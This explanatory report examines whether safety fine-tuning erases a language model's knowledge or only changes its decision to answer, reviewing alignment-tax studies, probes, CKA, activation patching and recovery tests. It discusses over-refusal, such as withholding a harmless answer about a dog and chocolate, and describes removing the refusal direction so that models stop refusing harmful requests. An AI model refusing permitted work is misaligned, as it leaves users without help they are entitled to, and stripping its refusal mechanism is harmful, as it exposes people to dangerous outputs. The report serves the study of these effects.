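# Does safety fine-tuning damage perception and knowledge, or only the decision to answer?

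## What safety fine-tuning changes and what counts as a loss

Safety fine-tuning trains an existing AI model further so that it refuses harmful requests or handles them safely. Companies apply it to chat assistants before release because a model that has had only its initial training will often comply with harmful requests, such as a request for burglary instructions. Safety fine-tuning also tends to make the model refuse some harmless requests, answer others less fully, or score lower on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Researchers call a refusal of a harmless request a false refusal, or over-refusal. This report uses "utility loss" to mean any fall in usefulness on harmless tasks, including false refusals.

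When a model scores lower after safety fine-tuning, the training may have damaged its ability to read the question, recall facts or reason, or it may have changed only how readily the model answers. You can't tell which from the score alone. The difference matters because a light correction may restore an ability the model still has, while developers would have to teach it a lost one again.

### From a prompt to an answer

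A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the prompt, it computes a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates that vector in each of several dozen layers. The vector at a given layer is the model's representation of the input at that point. Through attention, the vector at one position can draw on the vectors at earlier positions but not later ones, and the answer comes from the vector at the last position after the final layer (Laubrock, 2026, *Represented but misread*).

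The model converts that last vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again to pick the next one. A long answer takes several hundred of these choices, and each depends on the ones before it. The model's output policy is its tendency to produce one response rather than another, including whether it answers at all.

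Pretraining, the first and longest stage, consists of predicting the next token in enormous amounts of text. The model stores what it retains from that text in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input, and has no separate database of facts. It retrieves a fact when the prompt mentions the fact's subject. As the layers process the name of a city, for example, they add information associated with that city to the vector, and attention carries some of it to the position where the answer forms. Researchers only partly understand this process, but a fact stored in the weights can clearly fail to enter the representation, or enter it and still not reach the answer.

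A vision-language model adds an image encoder to the language model. The encoder is a separate network that cuts a picture into patches and computes a vector for each. A small connecting module converts these vectors into the format the language model uses, and the language model then treats them as extra positions in the prompt. If developers freeze the encoder's weights during safety fine-tuning, it produces the same vectors for the same picture as before, so any new error about the picture must arise in the connecting module or the language model.

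### Training methods and other interventions

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to teach refusal. Developers collect harmful requests, pair each with a refusal, and adjust the model's weights to make each token of that refusal more probable.

Preference training teaches a model from comparisons between replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several replies to the same prompt, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the rankings, and its predictions serve as the reward for further training. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used RLHF to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, with about 13,000 prompts for initial supervised fine-tuning (SFT), 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement stage. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward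 model and trains directly on pairs of chosen and rejected replies. In safety training, the chosen reply to a harmful request is a refusal.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which developers can combine with either kind of training, freezes the model's original weights and trains a small addition to them. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) describes this addition as less than 1 percent of the model's parameters.

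Evidence on utility loss comes from quite different interventions, and a result from one may not hold for another. Safety-specific training uses data about harmful requests and little else. General post-training turns a raw text predictor into an assistant by teaching it to follow instructions, adopt a tone and refuse, often all at once. Comparing Meta's Llama-2 with Llama-2-Chat measures the combined effect of this training, so gains from instruction-following may hide losses from refusal training.

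A safety prompt is text that the developer places before the user's message. It does not change the model's weights, so it cannot erase a fact, and the old performance returns when the developer removes the prompt. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., 2021) introduced context distillation, which trains a model to make the same predictions without a prompt that it used to make with one. The resulting model behaves almost like a prompted one, but its weights have changed.

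### One failed question, four possible faults

Suppose a dog owner asks a model, "My dog weighs 10 kilos and has eaten 20 grams of milk chocolate. Is that a lethal dose?" The answer is no. Each gram of milk chocolate contains roughly 2 milligrams of theobromine, the main compound that makes it poisonous to dogs. The dog has therefore taken in about 4 milligrams per kilo of body weight, and mild symptoms start at around 20. Suppose the model answered correctly before safety fine-tuning but fails to afterwards.

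The model may misread the input. The words "lethal dose" may now dominate its representation of the question, so that it resembles a request for help with poisoning an animal. If the owner had sent a photo of the wrapper, the model might have misread the printed weight. Second, the model may no longer know the figure for theobromine because training overwrote it. Third, it may have both figures but get the division wrong. Finally, it may have everything it needs to answer correctly but withhold the answer, telling the owner only to contact a vet.

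The reply alone seldom shows which of these happened. A model may refuse because it misread the question, or because it read the question correctly but has an overcautious output policy. A wrong number can come from a missing fact or an arithmetic slip. "I'm not sure" may reflect real ignorance or a habit instilled by training, so the term abstention covers every case of declining to answer, whatever reason the model gives. A model can also withhold help only in part. If it gives the right verdict but buries it under four sentences of warnings, most benchmarks would mark the reply correct. To detect that kind of loss, researchers need to compare helpfulness, for example with Safety Cost, which counts how often judges prefer the answers of a model without its refusal mechanism.

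### History of the term "alignment tax"

Much of the literature calls all four faults the *alignment tax*. Wiktionary traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who attributed the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Researchers began measuring it in language models in 2021. These early results come from models far weaker than today's, and none isolates the effect of safety training.

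Askell and colleagues at Anthropic measured how a prompt affected language models' performance. The prompt consisted of 14 fictional conversations with a polite and accurate assistant, about 4,600 words in all, and included no refusals. On two Python coding tests, the smaller models did worse with the prompt, while those with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better. On Lambada, a language-prediction test, prompting and context distillation both lowered scores slightly at every model size, although formatting details changed the scores much more than the prompt did.

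In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues applied the term "alignment tax" to training. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on reading comprehension, commonsense completion and French-to-English translation, and they greatly reduced the drop by mixing updates on pretraining text into reinforcement learning. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) again found that the effect depended on model size. Small models lost accuracy on a wide range of tests after RLHF, while the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved when the prompt contained no examples and stayed level when it did.

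Jan Leike, one of the two team leads on InstructGPT, then distinguished the performance tax from the cost of developing an aligned model and the delay before deploying it. His essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (GreaterWrong's *alignment tax* page records a link to it from January 2023) proposed measuring the performance tax by the extra computation an aligned model needs to match its unaligned counterpart. If the aligned model must always generate two answers and keep the better one to match it, the tax is 100 percent. Leike noted that refusing legitimate uses may add to the tax without showing up on standard benchmarks.

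Later in 2023, *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* reported that the tax grew as the reward rose during training, and that averaging the weights from before and after RLHF gave the best compromise among the remedies tested. By 2025, "safety tax" was a common term for the drop in reasoning accuracy after reasoning models undergo safety fine-tuning, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) devoted a section to it.

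Definitions in current use are subtractions. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the tax as

Δ = Φ(θ_pre) − Φ(θ_safe),

where Φ is the score on a set of general tests, θ_pre the weights before safety training and θ_safe the weights after it. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) contains nearly the same formula, averaged over several benchmarks, under the name "catastrophic forgetting". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a secondary source, reserves that name for information that the weights no longer encode, and uses "alignment tax" for knowledge that is still there but harder to trigger. The same ten-point drop can therefore count as forgetting in one publication and as suppression in another, before anyone has looked inside the model.

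### Changed behaviour, forgetting, or both

The shallow alignment hypothesis supports the view that safety fine-tuning suppresses answers rather than damaging the knowledge behind them. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) describes it as the idea that some forms of post-training alter refusals and other visible responses more readily than they alter the model's broader knowledge and reasoning. Similarly, the earlier superficial alignment hypothesis of 2023 holds that, in post-training generally, "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training" and later stages mostly teach format.

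Vergara-Browne and colleagues made the 2023 proposal measurable by asking how short a program can be and still bring a given model to a given score. For some tasks in mathematics, translation and instruction-following, 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance. Models that had only been pretrained could reach similar levels, but often needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes. Post-training cut that length by orders of magnitude, which suggests that it makes stored abilities easier to reach. The experiments did not test whether further refusal training can damage those abilities. Critics cited in the same work object that many tasks need a great deal of fine-tuning before performance levels off.

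The best-known evidence on safety fine-tuning concerns the opening words of a reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave models 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 percent of the time. The corresponding base model, which had no safety training, produced harmful replies 68.6 percent of the time. When the researchers forced the base model's replies to open with "I apologize, but I cannot", that rate fell to 2.1 percent, without changing any weights. They then fed harmful answers to both models and compared the probabilities each assigned to the next token at every position. These probabilities differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that.

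Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data and the reward. People who write example refusals do not begin with half a harmful answer and then refuse, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces the harmful openings that RLHF would penalize. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) also gives a mathematical argument that SFT and DPO mainly change the early tokens, and that a model given a long opening still continues it much as the base model would.

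This is encouraging but indirect evidence about utility loss, because all the prompts in Qi and colleagues' comparison were harmful and the chat models had gone through general post-training. "Shallow" here also refers to a token's position in the reply, not to how many layers changed. Other researchers have located components or directions that control refusal inside particular models. These findings support the view that some refusal behaviour is modular in the models tested, but Ulurmak and Kurban, who reviewed 373 studies, warn against concluding that safety as a whole is "merely an appended filter".

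The argument that safety fine-tuning causes real forgetting is based on how it changes the weights. Each training step moves them a small distance η against the gradient g_safe, the direction in which the safety loss rises fastest. Sun and colleagues explain that, to a first approximation, this changes the loss on a harmless task such as coding by −η(g_ref · g_safe), where g_ref is the gradient for that task. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their product is negative, so the loss rises and the model gets worse at coding. Their method removes the part of each safety update that overlaps with gradients from general tasks. It improved the balance of safety and utility in 7- and 8-billion-parameter models under safety-specific SFT and DPO.

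That result makes interference a credible cause, but it does not establish that anything was erased. Sun and colleagues define forgetting as a measurable drop in performance, and performance also drops when a model starts refusing coding questions it used to answer. They claim interference is only one of several mechanisms, and they list poorly calibrated refusals as another.

Work from 2025 and 2026 supports a third position, that the outcome depends on the method and the task. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before it commits to a reply. The resulting change extends beyond the first tokens and across the assessment, peaking near the decision and fading afterwards. *SafeSteer* (2026) compares two models with the original on 300 general-purpose prompts. The last-layer representations of a "teacher" model, altered along a refusal direction (the difference between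 mean activations on refused and answered inputs), shifted severely. Those of a "student" that learned safe behaviour from this teacher overlapped almost entirely with the original model's. The comparison used a two-dimensional projection, which could miss changes in other dimensions, but the gap between teacher and student is large.

Averages can hide such differences, because a model that loses ten correct answers and gains ten others shows no change in accuracy. Harmon (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore counted the items that models answered correctly before post-training and wrongly after it, and separately counted those that changed from wrong to right. SFT and reinforcement learning on base models brought moderate to large gains in mathematics and logic, with low to moderate forgetting. On models that were already instruction-tuned,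 small amounts of data changed little in either direction, and larger amounts gave mixed results. The study covered general post-training rather than safety fine-tuning specifically, and counting wrong answers does not show whether a model has lost a fact or is withholding it.

Laubrock also studied general post-training and found that it had opposite effects on two tasks. In the first, six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal vectors distinguished the two well, but the models' own answers did not, and post-training made those answers worse on average. In the second, judging whether negated statements were true, several base models failed to use information in their representations, and post-training fixed this.

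Laubrock could compare successive training stages on the authorship task in two models. In both, the change in the answers arose during SFT, and the weights responsible for it were in the early layers. So a change in how a model turns its representations into answers can begin well before the final steps of its computation.

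## How to test whether an ability is hidden or lost

Most benchmarks count a refusal as a wrong answer, so the place to start is to separate the two. Let a be the share of questions that a model answers and c its accuracy on the questions it answers. Its overall accuracy is

U = a × c.

With the subscript 0 for the model before safety fine-tuning and 1 for the model after it, the loss is a₀c₀ − a₁c₁. Subtracting and adding a₁c₀ splits this into two parts:

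U₀ − U₁ = c₀(a₀ − a₁) + a₁(c₀ − c₁).

The loss in overall accuracy after fine-tuning is c₀(a₀ − a₁) + a₁(c₀ − c₁), where a is the share of questions the model answers, c is its accuracy on those questions, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after fine-tuning. The first term is the loss from questions the model no longer answers, and the second is the loss from lower accuracy on those it still answers. Suppose a falls from 1.00 to 0.85 and c from 0.80 to 0.78. Overall accuracy then drops from 0.800 to 0.663, a loss of 0.137. The first term is 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.120 and the second is 0.85 × 0.02 = 0.017, so refusals seem to explain nearly nine-tenths of the loss.

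That conclusion holds only if the refused questions were of average difficulty. Suppose that on a test of 1,000 questions, the original model got 800 right, while the new one refuses 150 and gets 663 of the other 850 right. If the 150 were easy questions that the original model always got right, then it got 650 of the other 850 right, and the new model gets 13 more. If they were hard questions that the original always got wrong, the refusals removed no right answers, and right answers among the other 850 fell from 800 to 663. The formula gives 0.120 and 0.017 in both cases. False refusals occur mostly on questions that look sensitive, and there is no reason to expect these to be of average difficulty.

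Comparing the original and fine-tuned models question by question separates refusals from wrong answers. If the original model answered everything, the loss in accuracy is the number of questions that went from right to refused, plus those that went from right to wrong, minus those that went from wrong to right, all divided by the total number of questions. This is Harmon's method of counting individual changes, with refusals as a separate outcome. Some answers change by chance when the software samples tokens at random, so it helps to run the original model twice and count how many change without fine-tuning.

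The comparison should also report each benchmark separately. In *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning damaged performance on at least one other benchmark in 13 of 14 combinations of model and training data. One Qwen model trained on medical questions fell from 93.0 to 1.1 percent on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. But across the experiment 55 scores improved and only 30 fell, so an average would have hidden this drop.

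When a model refuses a question it used to get right, pairing doesn't show whether it could still answer correctly. The remaining tests are meant to check this.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. Researchers run labelled inputs through the model and record the activation vector h at one layer and token position. They fit weights w and a threshold t so that h gets one label if w·h is above t and the other if it is below, then measure the probe's accuracy on new inputs. For the question about the dog and the chocolate, the labels might separate worried owners from people who want to poison an animal. If the probe does well, h contains information that distinguishes the two groups, in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

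After safety fine-tuning, researchers can train a new probe on the model's activations or reuse, unchanged, a probe trained before fine-tuning. If a new probe succeeds, the information is still somewhere in the activations. Success with the old probe is stronger evidence, because the information must lie along much the same direction as before.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, used both kinds on 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. Their training data were ordinary and harmless, and in 84 of the 138 the training weakened refusals, so the intervention was closer to the reverse of safety fine-tuning. They measured how far apart a probe's scores on harmful and harmless requests lay:

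d′ = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / σ,

where each μ is a mean score and σ is the pooled standard deviation. Dividing d′ after fine-tuning by d′ before gives the retention, and a retention of 1 means that nothing changed. At the last token before the reply, the frozen probe had a median retention of 0.38 in the models whose refusals had weakened, and a retrained probe 0.67. Close to half of the apparent loss there was a change in how the model laid out the information. (At the end of the request itself, the frozen probe still recognised harm as well as before.)

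A fall in retention needs a control, because fine-tuning moves activations for many reasons. Cao and colleagues therefore froze another probe, which detected whether a request was longer than the median of its class, a property unrelated to harm. This probe's retention at the same token also fell, to 0.58 in the models with weakened refusals and 0.72 in the others. Only the harmfulness probe's drop beyond these levels is specific to harmfulness.

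A frozen probe can fail even when the model has lost nothing. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that if two models give identical output scores, then under standard conditions the final-layer vectors of one are an invertible affine transformation of the other's, h′ = Ah + b. The old probe's weights do not fit the new coordinates, but a retrained linear probe can find the same information, because a linear function of h is also linear in h′, apart from a constant. This also supports keeping probes simple, because a powerful classifier may learn the task itself and succeed on a representation that contains only the information needed to work out the answer.

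A failed linear probe is weak evidence that information has gone, because a more complex decoder may still recover it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes whether information is present, whether a linear probe can decode it, and how complex a decoder must be to recover it. In one case it describes, a nonlinear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

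Probes also rely on shortcuts in their data. On Cao and colleagues' own requests, the probes scored a random harmful request above a random harmless one at least 99.8% of the time, compared with 83% to 96% on requests from other collections. The drop was partly because the original harmful and harmless requests came from different sources.

The more serious limit is that a probe can pick up information the model does not use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that the features a probe weighted most overlapped only weakly with those that affected the model's behaviour. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed the model's output much more often than deleting the same number that mattered only to the probe. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, vectors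 at the objects' positions influenced the count even though probes could barely decode it from them. In the final layer, probes decoded the count accurately from the same positions, but replacing those vectors had little effect.

### Comparing whole representations

A probe tests for one property at a time. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares everything in two representations at once. Researchers give the same n inputs to both models and put the vectors from one layer into matrices X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. They subtract each column's mean, which is the centring, and compute

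CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. This is the linear version from Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. The result lies between 0 and 1. It amounts to tabulating the dot product of every pair of inputs in each model and measuring how well the two tables match, so a high score means that inputs close together in one model are close together in the other.

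Kornblith and colleagues designed CKA to ignore rotations and uniform scaling. If fine-tuning rotated every vector by 90 degrees in a plane, the cosine between each input's old and new vectors would be 0, but CKA would remain 1. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports both numbers because a low cosine can result from rotation alone, while a low CKA means that the relations between inputs changed.

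Computing CKA at every layer shows where fine-tuning changed a model. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) did this for four models after ordinary fine-tuning and found the largest changes in the later layers. But the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted principal components, the main directions of variation, from the last layer of the language model BERT, starting with the smallest. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the CKA difference between two copies of BERT trained from different random starting points. This took deleting 97 percent of the components. By then, a probe's accuracy at telling positive from negative film reviews had fallen from 80 to 63 percent, where guessing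 gives 50.

Because of the centring, CKA also misses any shift that adds the same vector to every representation, and such a shift can change answers. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on facts about fictitious people and then on facts about new people. The new training moved the representations of the old facts largely in one common direction, towards the new answers, and the models stopped giving the old answers. When the researchers subtracted the common part of the change from the output scores, recall of the old facts was almost perfect again.

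A low CKA score can also mislead. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes how researchers altered representations to produce CKA values chosen in advance while leaving the models' behaviour nearly unchanged. CKA is most useful for finding layers to test more closely.

### Cosine between directions

Many properties besides refusal have a direction in representation space, which researchers also compute as the difference between two means. They compare two directions u and v by the cosine of the angle between them, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which is near 1 when the directions are nearly the same and near 0 when they are nearly perpendicular. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so even 0.3 is a substantial overlap.

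Researchers can compare the same property before and after training, or two properties in one model. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after general post-training. They found that the direction separating true from false statements stayed much the same, while the refusal direction changed.

Two behaviours can affect each other even when their activation directions have low cosine similarity. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for safety refusals and for abstention in general, but changing activations along the abstention direction also changed how the models refused. An engineer trying to reduce needless "I'm not sure" replies could therefore affect safety unintentionally.

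Intervening on a direction is a better test of whether it matters. To strengthen a property, researchers add a multiple of its direction r to the activations, h ← h + λr. To remove it, they subtract the part of h that lies along r:

h ← h − r̂(r̂·h),

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. If a model starts answering harmless questions correctly once they remove the refusal direction, it must still have had the ability to do so.

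### Activation patching

Patching replaces one vector in a running model with a vector from another run. Du and colleagues used it to find where models process facts. They ran a model on a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and saved its vectors. Then they ran it on a false one, "The city of Seattle is in France", and swapped in a single saved vector at one layer and position. The measured output was

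log [P("TRUE") / P("FALSE")].

If swapping in a vector makes the model much more likely to judge the statement true, the vector at that layer and position contains information that leads to that judgment. Repeating the swap for every layer and position maps where this information is.

To compare models, researchers insert the original model's vector into the fine-tuned model. If the fine-tuned model then answers correctly again, its later layers can still use the old representation, and the fault lies in the computation that produces the new one. Du and colleagues found that such transfers from base to post-trained models almost always worked, but transfers in the other direction often failed.

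What a successful patch shows depends on its position. A vector taken just before the output may already contain the finished answer, so inserting it shows little more than that the model can still output that answer. A failed patch is also ambiguous, because the original vector may lack the necessary information, or the fine-tuned model may now encode information differently and be unable to use the old vector. The method also requires vectors with the same number of dimensions in both models, which normally means comparing two versions of one model.

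### Fixed answer options

When a model refuses to answer a question in its own words, researchers can list the possible answers in the prompt and take the one to which the model assigns the highest probability as its choice. For the dog question, they would compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and ignore that of "I'm sorry". If the right answer ranks first on questions the model refuses, the fault is probably in its output policy.

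The same method can show that a model still has knowledge when it answers wrongly. Palit and colleagues built a simplified memory model and trained it on new facts until it stopped producing the old ones. When they considered only the group of answers that the old facts came from, most old facts still ranked first. They saw a related effect when they trained OLMo 2 1B, a small pretrained language model, on documents full of new facts. Its recall of old facts rose slightly early in this training because answers had become more likely relative to other continuations, so the model produced more of the facts it already ranked correctly.

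However, multiple-choice questions are easier than open ones. A model that knows nothing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing, and a vague association may be enough to pick Paris from a list but not to name it unprompted. Scores for single options are also a poor measure of a model's ability to do long calculations. Researchers can distinguish a missing fact from a reasoning error by asking for the fact alone, then repeating the full question with the fact in the prompt. If the model still fails, its reasoning is at fault.

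### Recovery tests

A recovery test involves retraining the model briefly and measuring whether the old ability comes back. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) ran this test on artificial biographies in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. To avoid teaching the model the test answers, they retrained it on half of the old items for one pass and tested it on the other half. A model cannot learn one invented person's birthday from another's, so any recovery on the held-out half must come from stored knowledge. They called this recoverable loss spurious forgetting.

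Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested unlearning, which is training meant to delete dangerous knowledge. They retrained unlearned models on some of the supposedly deleted facts, then tested them on others that could not be guessed from the first set. For facts learned in pretraining, this restored 88 percent of the original accuracy, which suggests that unlearning had mostly made the facts harder to reach instead of removing them.

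Held-out items work less well for skills, because someone who practises half of a set of division problems gets better at the other half, whether or not they could divide before. The same difficulty arises with refusal. In one of Zheng and colleagues' experiments, ten training examples reduced the safety score of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 100 percent to zero, and ten harmful requests paired with refusals raised it to about 99. Ten examples seem too few to teach refusal from nothing, but giving the same ten to a model that never had safety training would settle the question.

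Comparing how fast a fine-tuned network relearns an ability with how fast a new network learns it can help show whether the ability was hidden or lost. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained a network on an artificial grammar, fine-tuned it on a version with some rules deleted, and then returned to the full grammar. After fine-tuning of moderate length, the network relearned most of the deleted rules much faster than a new network learned them from scratch. After long fine-tuning, it had lost this advantage. Slow relearning doesn't prove that the rules were erased, because fine-tuning had also made them steadily less probable, which took more steps to reverse.

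A stricter control compares two models that behave alike but have different histories. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers took a model with a certain ability and trained it to behave like one that had never had it. The first model still regained the ability faster than the second learned it.

Interventions that contain no examples of the old task avoid the risk of reteaching it. In OLMo 2 1B, Palit and colleagues removed the single strongest direction from the update to each weight matrix, which restored most of the lost facts. Removing a random direction of the same size did not change recall, so the benefit did not come merely from shrinking the update.

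Recovery tests support conclusions about a body of knowledge better than conclusions about a particular fact. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) developed a score for how accessible supposedly unlearned facts remained in a model. Models with higher scores recovered more after retraining, but the scores barely predicted which individual facts would return.

### When the original model is missing

All these comparisons need a model without safety training, which companies rarely release. A raw pretrained model is a poor substitute because it also hasn't been trained to follow instructions. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) instead measured Safety Cost against chat models with the refusal direction removed. This procedure edits the weights so that they add nothing along that direction to the model's activations, and it requires no new training data.

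Editing a model to remove its refusal mechanism does not restore the model as it was before safety training. If safety fine-tuning overwrote a fact, that fact is missing from both the safety-trained and edited versions, so comparing them cannot detect the loss. The edit may also damage other abilities, which would make the safety-trained model look better than it should. Safety Cost measured this way captures only how the refusal mechanism affects answers, not all the effects of safety training.

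Yoon and colleagues checked their method by training two versions of Qwen3-8B-Base. They trained both on the same 60,000 general instructions in several languages, then one on 20,000 English safety examples and the other on 20,000 additional general instructions. In English, the judges preferred the version without safety data 57.9 percent of the time, close to the 57.4 percent for the edited version of the larger Qwen3-32B. In Chinese, the figures were 41.5 and 55.6 percent. Yoon and colleagues attribute the gap in Chinese to the large amount of Chinese in the released model's safety training. Training matched pairs is the cleaner design, although here the version without safety data was also trained on more data in languages other than English.

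### Matching results to faults

No single test can identify a fault, but some combinations of results rule out most explanations. The table assumes that researchers gave the original and fine-tuned models the same questions and that the original model answered them correctly.

| Pattern after safety fine-tuning | Fault it supports |
|---|---|
| The model refuses, but the right option still ranks first, and removing the refusal direction brings back correct answers | Output policy: the model withholds an answer it can produce |
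| Answers remain correct, but judges prefer those of a matched model without safety training | Output policy: the model answers less fully |
| Retrained probes, linear and nonlinear, can no longer extract a detail of the input, and patching in the original model's early vectors restores the answer | Perception: the model misreads the input |
| A frozen probe fails, a retrained linear probe succeeds, and answers are unchanged | No fault: the representation has changed its layout |
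| Free answers are wrong, but retraining on other facts restores the held-out ones | Access: the knowledge is stored but hidden (spurious forgetting) |
| The model fails with free answers and fixed options, retraining on other facts does not help, and it relearns the missing ones no faster than a model that never knew them | Knowledge: the fact is probably lost |
| The model gives each fact correctly on its own but fails the full question, even with the facts in the prompt | Reasoning: relearning speed can then indicate whether the skill is hidden or lost |

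## How a model decides to refuse

Between the user's request and its reply, a chat model processes a few tokens that belong to the chat template, fixed text that the software adds to mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The vector at the last template token determines the first word of the reply. Researchers therefore look for the decision to refuse at the last token of the request, where the model first has the whole request to draw on, and at the last token of the template.

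### From the request to the first word

Suppose someone asks how to rob a bank. Attention in the early layers combines the words, so the vector at the end of the request differs from the one a harmless request would produce. Later layers use this difference at the last template token to make openings such as "I can't" more probable. The software picks one of these openings, and the model generates the rest of the refusal as a continuation of it.

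In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) measured these stages in 18 pairs of base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each layer updates a vector twice, first through attention and then through a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one position at a time. To measure harm recognition, they trained linear probes on each update to distinguish harmful from harmless requests. To measure refusal, they converted the vectors before and after each update into token probabilities, as if the model had to reply at that point. They then recorded how far the update shifted the odds from compliant words towards refusing ones.

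In all 36 models, probes distinguished the requests better from attention updates than from MLP updates, and the gap was widest in the early layers. But in every post-trained model, the MLPs did more than attention to raise the odds of refusal on harmful requests relative to harmless ones, mostly in the late layers. The two kinds of update were also linked. When the researchers altered attention updates early in the network, the final odds of refusal changed, and resetting the later MLP updates to their original values undid much of that change.

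The base models already separated harmful from harmless requests. Post-training did not systematically improve that separation, but it strengthened the MLPs' net contribution to refusal in all 18 pairs. The final quarter of the layers supplied a median of 64 percent of the positive contribution after post-training, up from 23 percent before. The post-training was general, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of refusal training.

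Six of the Qwen models can write out their reasoning before they answer. Harmfulness remained readable throughout the reasoning, but the MLPs' push towards refusal stayed weak until the position just before the visible answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* had also found the largest effects of alignment at the start of the reply.

A model may not complete the decision to refuse in a single pass through its layers. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports an experiment on a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Adding a harm-detection direction in the middle of the network made refusal words more probable for about two layers, but the effect had disappeared by the output. When the researchers added the direction again at every new token, much of the refusal behaviour returned.

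Some refusals in commercial products come from separate classifiers rather than from the model itself. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* describes classifiers that monitor the inputs and outputs of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, for content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The page warns that they sometimes block legitimate requests. Examining the model's activations would not explain such a block.

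### The refusal direction

To measure how strongly a model tends towards refusal, researchers use the refusal direction. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) defines it at each layer as

r = mean of h over refused requests − mean of h over answered requests,

where h is the activation vector at a chosen token near the end of the prompt. The projection of an activation onto this direction is a single number,

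p = r̂ · h,

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. A higher p places the activation further towards the refused requests. The number means little by itself, so researchers compare it with the averages of the two groups. If answered requests average 2 and refused ones 10, a request at 6 lies halfway between them.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that adding this direction to the activations of chat models made the models refuse harmless instructions, and that removing it largely stopped them from refusing harmful ones.

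Describing refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal and found that the directions differed. Refusals based on safety or content policy had directions similar to each other, while refusals because the model lacked an ability or the request was unclear had less similar directions. Adding any of these directions still produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core of features that all the categories share.

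The examples used to compute the direction also affect what it measures. In the 2024 work, the direction is the difference between the averages for harmful and harmless requests. Chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so this difference mixes harmfulness with refusal. A high projection could mean that the model represents the request as harmful, that it is about to refuse, or both.

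A model may refuse a harmless request because it misreads the request as harmful or because its output policy is overcautious. To tell which, researchers treat the model's judgment of harmfulness and its refusal as separate variables, and look for cases where one changes without the other.

### Requests where harmfulness and refusal disagree

The most useful cases are the model's mistakes, when it answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared these with requests that the model handled correctly. At the last token of the request, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, so harmful requests that the model answered were closer to other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to other harmless ones. At the last template token, the activations grouped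 by whether the model refused, so harmless requests that it was about to refuse were closer to the refused harmful requests.

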